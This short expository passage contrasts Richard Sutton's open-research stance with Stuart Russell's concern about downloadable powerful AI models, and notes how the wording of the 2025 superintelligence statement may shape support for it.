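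Sutton and Russell also disagree about sharing research openly. Sutton co-founded the Openmind Research Institute in 2023, and NUS reports that the institute gives away all its research so that no country can control it. Russell counts powerful AI models that anyone can download among the main dangers.

The wording of a proposal can change who supports it. According to The Decoder, Russell described the 2025 statement on superintelligence as a "proposal to require adequate safety measures". The statement asks for a prohibition, and someone who opposes that might still vote for adequate safety measures.
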